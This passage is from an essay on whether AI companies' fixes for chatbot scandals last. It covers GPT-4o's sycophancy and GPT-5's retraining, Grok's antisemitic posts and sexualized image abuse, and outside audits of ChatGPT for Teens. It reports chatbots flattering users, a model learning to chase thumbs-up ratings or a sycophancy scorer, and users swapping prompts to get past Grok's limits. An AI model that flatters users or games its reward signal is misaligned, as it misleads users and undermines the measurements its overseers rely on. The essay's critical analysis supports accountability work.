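Social media can also make people seem angrier than they are. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), the psychologist William Brady and colleagues analyzed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. Users became more likely to express outrage after their earlier outrage earned likes and shares. For *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks inflates beliefs about intergroup hostility* (2023), Brady and another team asked Twitter users how outraged they had felt when writing a recent tweet, then asked other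 people to judge the outrage in those tweets. Readers saw more outrage than the writers reported. In follow-up experiments, overestimating individuals' outrage also led people to overestimate the outrage of the whole group.

Both studies were about moral and political argument, and complaints about chatbots often aren't. The April protest was full of jokes, and much of the August one expressed sadness. Still, the basic mechanisms probably apply here too. A funny screenshot of ChatGPT praising a terrible idea earns likes just as an angry tweet does, so people who posted one had good reason to look for another. Executives who read hundreds of furious messages in a weekend may likewise overestimate how furious their customers are.

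Given these findings, a developer has reason to discount the volume and intensity of a protest, but not a fault that anyone can reproduce. If ChatGPT tells a user that a soggy cereal cafe has potential, the reply is equally bad whether the person who posted it was outraged or bored. The research therefore matters less for the April protest, where users had the model's words as evidence. In August, the main evidence was how people felt and how many felt that way, which social media tends to distort.

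That doesn't make the feelings false. Boles cites a poll in which 27% of Americans reported using chatbots for personal matters such as relationship advice, romantic chats or social connection. Most of these users aren't attached the way Abbey is, but a company would be unwise to assume that only the people posting would mind losing a familiar model.

### Asking a thousand people

A developer can also ask people who aren't already complaining. On August 27, 2025, less than three weeks after promising to restore GPT-4o, OpenAI published *Collective alignment*, which reports that the company asked over 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and compared their views with the Model Spec. The participants largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed parts of it where they didn't. The company had earlier run pilot studies with around 1,000 people.

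LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a secondary summary, puts the agreement at 80%, describes participants from more than 50 countries of origin, and mentions revised guidelines on generating political content. The agreement rate is encouraging, but it depends on which questions OpenAI asked, and adding easy ones would raise it.

OpenAI wrote the prompts itself, basing them on parts of the February 2025 Model Spec where people might reasonably differ, such as how to be fair and how to present a range of opinions. In a related OpenAI exercise that began with the same prompts, participants rated possible criteria for a good answer. They gave positive ratings to things the model should do and negative ratings to things it should avoid, with a number from 0 to 10 to show how much they cared. Participants could also write their own criteria, but nobody else rated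 those.

This has clear advantages over reading angry posts. Each person counts once, people who would never post are included, and participants can say they care only a little. But the sample is still small for some purposes. If 1,000 participants came evenly from 50 countries, each country would have 20, and an estimate for any one of them could easily be off by 22 percentage points in either direction. OpenAI would struggle to detect any but the largest differences between, say, Japanese and American users.

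A survey like this would almost certainly not have caught Bing's behavior. If Microsoft had asked 1,000 people whether a search engine should tell a married man that he doesn't love his wife, they would have said no, but nobody at Microsoft expected Bing to do that. Surveys can help decide how a chatbot should behave, but someone still has to find out what it does in practice.

With GPT-4o, the result might have depended on how the question was worded. Few people would agree that a chatbot should flatter them. But if OpenAI had shown the same people two replies to a question of their own, many might have picked the more flattering one, as users did in its A/B test. Asking both ways would have been most useful, because a large gap between what people approve of and what they choose is a warning sign of sycophancy. OpenAI could have found that sign before April, without waiting for users to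 complain.

Gemini's pictures are the best example of where a survey could have helped. Nearly everyone would have agreed that pictures of the Founding Fathers should be historically accurate, though Google would have needed to think of the question. A survey would have been more useful for requests with no single right answer, such as a picture of a CEO or a nurse. Asking people what they expect to see could have given companies a better idea of how far to adjust the pictures, which they hadn't learned from the outcries.

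A broad survey would help the people in the #keep4o campaign least. If one ChatGPT user in 1,000 chose GPT-4o each day, a random sample of 1,000 users would include one such person on average, and more than a third of the time it would include none. To learn what GPT-4o's users stood to lose, OpenAI would have had to survey them separately, and it had six months to do so between restoring the model and retiring it.

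## Do the repairs outlast the outcry?

An outcry usually dies down once people stop seeing the behavior that caused it. A developer can achieve this by deleting a few posts or by retraining the model, and the two may look the same to outsiders for weeks. But deleting posts doesn't change the model, so the fault can return more easily than it could after retraining.

| Repair | Example | What could bring the fault back |
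|---|---|---|
| Hide the conduct | Bing's turn caps, Gemini's pause | Lifting the restriction, or a way around it |
| Undo a change | GPT-4o's rollback | A similar change later |
| Retrain the model | GPT-5's training against sycophancy | A later round of training with other goals |
| Test before release | OpenAI's sycophancy evaluations | A fault outside the test, or a manager who overrules it |
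| Write a rule | Google's 2024 guidelines for Gemini | A lack of checks on whether the model complies |

The repairs near the bottom can apply to future models, but they aren't enough on their own. OpenAI had a rule against sycophancy but no launch test for it, and the rule didn't stop the release of HH.

The repairs at the top are popular because they are fast. Stan (2026), in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*, reports that an AI feature in Google Earth lasted one day. A company can easily withdraw a new feature because few people depend on it yet, but it can't easily withdraw ChatGPT, which many people already depend on.

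### ChatGPT after the rollback

On May 8, 2025, ten days after OpenAI began the rollback, Adler asked whether ChatGPT was fixed and what a sycophancy test would have shown if OpenAI had run one. The rollback alone couldn't have fully fixed ChatGPT, because the restored version, GG, was sycophantic too.

OpenAI had promised deeper changes by then. It would treat behavioral problems, including deception and personality flaws, as reasons to block a launch. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to list known limitations when it announced an update.

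The retraining reached the public on August 7, about 100 days after the rollback. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that system prompts are easy to change but affect a model's answers less than further training does. OpenAI scored GPT-5's replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal.

On a fixed set of prompts that could draw out flattery, GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its slower "thinking" model 0.040, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on real conversations, GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

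This is the best evidence from the three episodes that a repair addressed more than the complaint. OpenAI made the change even though the jokes about soggy cereal had stopped by August.

These figures don't show how much the rollback had achieved, because OpenAI compared GPT-5 with the latest GPT-4o, not with HH. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 to do well on a sycophancy score, so the model might have learned to avoid only the flattery that the scorer detects, much as HH had learned to earn thumbs-up ratings. If OpenAI measured the result with a similar scorer, the figures could miss other flattery.

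Outside testers also found improvement on a related question. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, compared the two models in October 2025 and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. An MIT lab also found GPT-5 much better in simulated crises, but it handled users' feelings of addiction to chatbots less well.

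### The push for daily users

That same October, OpenAI retrained its default model again with the help of more than 170 mental health experts. According to OpenAI, the retrained model gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations.

Inside OpenAI, Nick Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he said the safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. Around the same time, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", so ChatGPT could be friendlier again.

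A company can pursue both goals honestly, but a target for daily users rewards whatever brings people back, as HH did.

OpenAI reported that its next model, GPT-5.1 Instant, beat the August version of GPT-5 on all of a set of difficult safety evaluations, but did slightly worse than the October version on mental health and emotional reliance. Nothing ties this decline to Turley's memo. OpenAI measured the decline and launched the model. That may have been reasonable, but it shows that a release test can only block a launch if somebody decides how bad a result has to be.

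### What the 2026 measurements show

In spring 2026, Anthropic published figures on sycophancy in conversations where people asked its chatbot, Claude, for personal guidance. In a passage that Willison quotes, the company says it used an automatic classifier that checked, for example, whether Claude kept its position when challenged and whether its praise matched the merit of the idea. The classifier detected sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

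The average hides the conversations where flattery may matter most, since relationship advice often involves the kind of dispute that Cheng and colleagues studied. Claude being franker on other subjects does little to help someone who asks about a quarrel with their sister.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) audits SycEval, a benchmark that checks whether a model abandons its answer when a user disputes it. Every model gave way to some extent, whether the user's objection was strong or weak. But the amount depended on details that have little to do with sycophancy, such as where the tester put the formatting instruction in the prompt, and these details can change which of two models looks more sycophantic.

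A developer could report progress between two versions when it had changed only the layout of the test. To know whether a repair has lasted, someone has to run exactly the same test on each new model, and ideally a few differently worded ones. A public outcry doesn't produce either kind of test, and people who made fun of ChatGPT in April 2025 had no reason to ask it the same questions again in October.

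### Grok and the three lines

Elon Musk, who had pressed Google to fix Gemini, had a worse problem with his own chatbot in July 2025. Grok, developed by his company xAI, replies to people publicly on X. On July 4, Musk announced that it had improved "significantly". On July 7, according to Maginative, xAI updated some of the code that controls how Grok runs on X. Grok then praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".

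xAI started deleting posts and said it was now blocking hate speech before Grok could post it, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported. The apology, which iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reproduces, gives the update's life as 16 hours. None of the three main episodes ended that quickly.

xAI also looked for the cause by removing parts of Grok's instructions to see which ones mattered, a method called ablation. It published the three lines it blamed, which Willison (2025) quotes. One told Grok not to be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", another to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its values and to reinforce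 hate speech already in the thread.

This resembles Microsoft's explanation that Bing mirrored users' tone. It is better supported because xAI tested the lines, although outsiders cannot verify the results.

xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model, but Musk seemed to disagree. On July 12, he wrote that he had spent several hours on the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He was complaining that Grok tended to be either too "woke" or "mechahitler", so he may have meant its politics in general rather than the July 8 posts.

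Deleting the three lines was a lasting repair if they were the whole problem, but if the model had learned to produce this material readily, another careless instruction could bring it out again. Both explanations could be partly true, since an instruction to match a hateful thread does more damage in a model that has learned less resistance to hate.

Grok had also drawn criticism that May for bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt and began publishing Grok's prompts. A company can break a system prompt as quickly as it can fix one, and it can easily treat a prompt edit as too small to need a release test.

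### What moves an owner who shrugs off criticism

The next scandal was about something many users wanted. In December 2025, Grok's image generation and editing features became available to everyone on X. By January, people were using them to make realistic sexualized pictures of real people, mostly women. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate's figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

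Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans, and other countries opened or widened investigations. xAI stopped non-paying users from generating or editing images. Virginia's attorney general later argued that the restriction didn't stop the abuse and "simply made that generation profitable" (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*).

X also announced in January that it had made changes to stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes. According to Virginia's lawsuit, users could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website, and openly traded prompts for getting around the limits on X. If that is right, the repair applied only to X, where the public was looking.

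These are allegations. The company, which has since renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, says it promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it reports offenders to the police. But the lawsuit also quotes xAI's published instructions, which told Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" don't necessarily mean someone is underage. An outsider could have read and objected to those lines before anyone misused the tool, which is an argument for publishing system prompts.

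Musk's companies do sometimes respond to criticism. xAI apologized for the July posts and fixed them within a day. Hardly anyone wanted a chatbot that praised Hitler, so the company lost little by stopping it. Stopping the images, however, risked losing paying users. xAI had also marketed Grok as willing to answer "spicy questions" that other AI systems reject, and some of the criticism works as advertising for a product sold on breaking other companies' rules.

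Legal pressure has slowly had some effect on X. In December 2025, the European Union fined the platform €120 million for breaking its transparency rules, in a case unrelated to Grok's images. Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026) reports that the EU announced on July 15, 2026, that it had accepted X's proposed remedies. But Musk also went to court to overturn the fine, and in September the US government said it would join him, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

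The fine led the platform's owner to propose repairs in about seven months, even while fighting it. That is only one case, and changing how a platform shares information is probably easier than giving up a popular feature. The EU's investigation of Grok will be a better test. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or should first enforce the ones it has, and she doubts that regulators can handle more contested content if they can't enforce the law on child abuse.

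### From outcry to law

A law can outlast an outcry by years. It can also preserve the outcry's blind spots.

Gemini's pictures became an example in US policy in July 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order describes a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that put accuracy first and whose developers haven't deliberately built in partisan or ideological judgments. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to update their purchasing policies by March 2026, ask vendors for documents about their models, and give staff a way to report answers that break these principles.

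Google had brought back its pictures of people almost a year before the order, so the order came too late to help with the fault it cites. It also covers much more than that fault. Nearly everyone can agree on what the Founding Fathers looked like, but people disagree about which answers are ideological, and under the order the government decides that for its own purchases. Vendors can meet part of the requirement by disclosing things like their system prompts, which is close to what John Carmack had asked for during the Gemini episode.

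States pursued flattery differently, as a consumer protection issue. In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, xAI and other companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked for pre-release safety tests and independent audits, and warned that such outputs might already break state law. Six months later, a group of states demanded OpenAI's internal records on sycophancy. OpenAI had also already faced five lawsuits over deaths by November 2025.

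These actions can produce evidence that was unavailable to the public. Users who hated HH could post screenshots of it, but a subpoena can obtain the test scores and employees' messages about them.

Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on November 23, 2026, also under consumer protection laws. Virginia wants $2,500 for each willful violation, so the penalty would reach $100 million only if a court found 40,000 violations. The state is also asking for the companies' gains from the conduct and an order to stop it. For companies this size, the order may matter more than the money. The EU's ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the first week of December, about 11 months after the January outcry.

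Some states regulate companion chatbots. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows a user is a minor, California also requires it to remind the user, at least every three hours in a continuing conversation, that they are talking to a machine and that they should take a break.

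A rule about reminders is easy to check, but a law against telling someone they did nothing wrong is much harder to write. Legislators may therefore also be slow to address the harms that never caused a backlash.

### Does exposure produce repair?

Some older evidence suggests that publicly naming a company gets results. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) followed up on Gender Shades, an audit of commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. That audit named IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, and showed that their software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with other people.

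Within seven months, all three companies released new versions, with error rates for darker-skinned women 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't named, and found error rates of 31.37% and 22.50% for the same group.

The unnamed companies serve as a rough control group, but Raji and Buolamwini report only one round of results for Amazon and Kairos, so we can't tell whether those two had been improving more slowly or had started further behind. There were also only five companies, and the ones named weren't chosen at random. The best clue is that one named company's error rate fell by 30.4 points, so it must have started above 30%, about where Amazon still was. That fits the idea that naming made a difference.

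The named companies also knew which photographs the auditors had used. They might have improved on faces like those and less on others.

Still, the audit gave the companies an error rate for each group, which an outcry doesn't provide. Anyone who repeated the test could see whether those rates had changed. Overall error also fell, by 5.72 to 8.3 points, so the companies hadn't improved the software for one group by making it worse for everybody else.

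### Testing from outside

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17, on August 18, 2026. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* describes tests that the nonprofit ran on teenagers' accounts in July and early August and repeated after the launch. The two rounds used more than 4,000 prompts in total and allow a before-and-after comparison, which was missing when Microsoft fixed Bing.

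Child psychiatrists reviewed 390 prompts about mental health and decided in advance that 201 of them called for pointing the user to help. Testers then checked how ChatGPT responded.

| Response to the 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any of these or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
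| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

If nothing had changed, a gap as large as the one for hotlines would appear only about one time in 40. The drop from 77% to 74% could easily be due to chance. The averages also hide large changes in both directions. For depression, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3%, while for drug and alcohol use it rose from 4% to 58%.

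A teenager could hardly have noticed any of this. Someone who asks about depression in September and gets a kind, sensible answer doesn't know that in July the answer would probably have included a phone number. The clinical reviewers thought much of the advice was sound, and in some areas better than before, which makes the missing number even easier to overlook.

The review also tested a written rule. OpenAI had updated its Model Spec to say that, with users under 18, ChatGPT shouldn't suggest it has personal feelings for them or encourage emotional dependence. Common Sense Media ran 168 prompts on subjects such as friendship and growing up before and after the launch, and most of the answers were functionally identical. When a tester wrote that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, ChatGPT replied both times, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

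In one simulated crisis, a tester posing as a teenager described hearing voices after four days without sleep. ChatGPT interrupted the conversation to ask which of two responses the user preferred. OpenAI may not have planned to train on the answer, but a year and a half after HH, it was still asking people what they liked when their preference was a very poor guide to what they needed.

Common Sense Media rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it is safe. That conclusion depends on the nonprofit's own standards, including a 95% threshold for responding to severe harms. A parent could accept the measurements without agreeing that a ban is better than an imperfect product. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the new teen settings may not have caused the differences in test results. The nonprofit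 also didn't calculate how often its reviewers agreed.

But readers can argue about these weaknesses because Common Sense Media published its methods. It also showed a draft to OpenAI, whose reply exposed a problem with one of the most alarming findings. Testers had created more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked them to parents and discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour, and no parent got an alert. OpenAI explained that alerts don't work until accounts have been linked for about three hours. Common Sense Media stood by its interpretation because some of the test accounts had been linked for longer than that. OpenAI added the three-hour requirement to its help pages.
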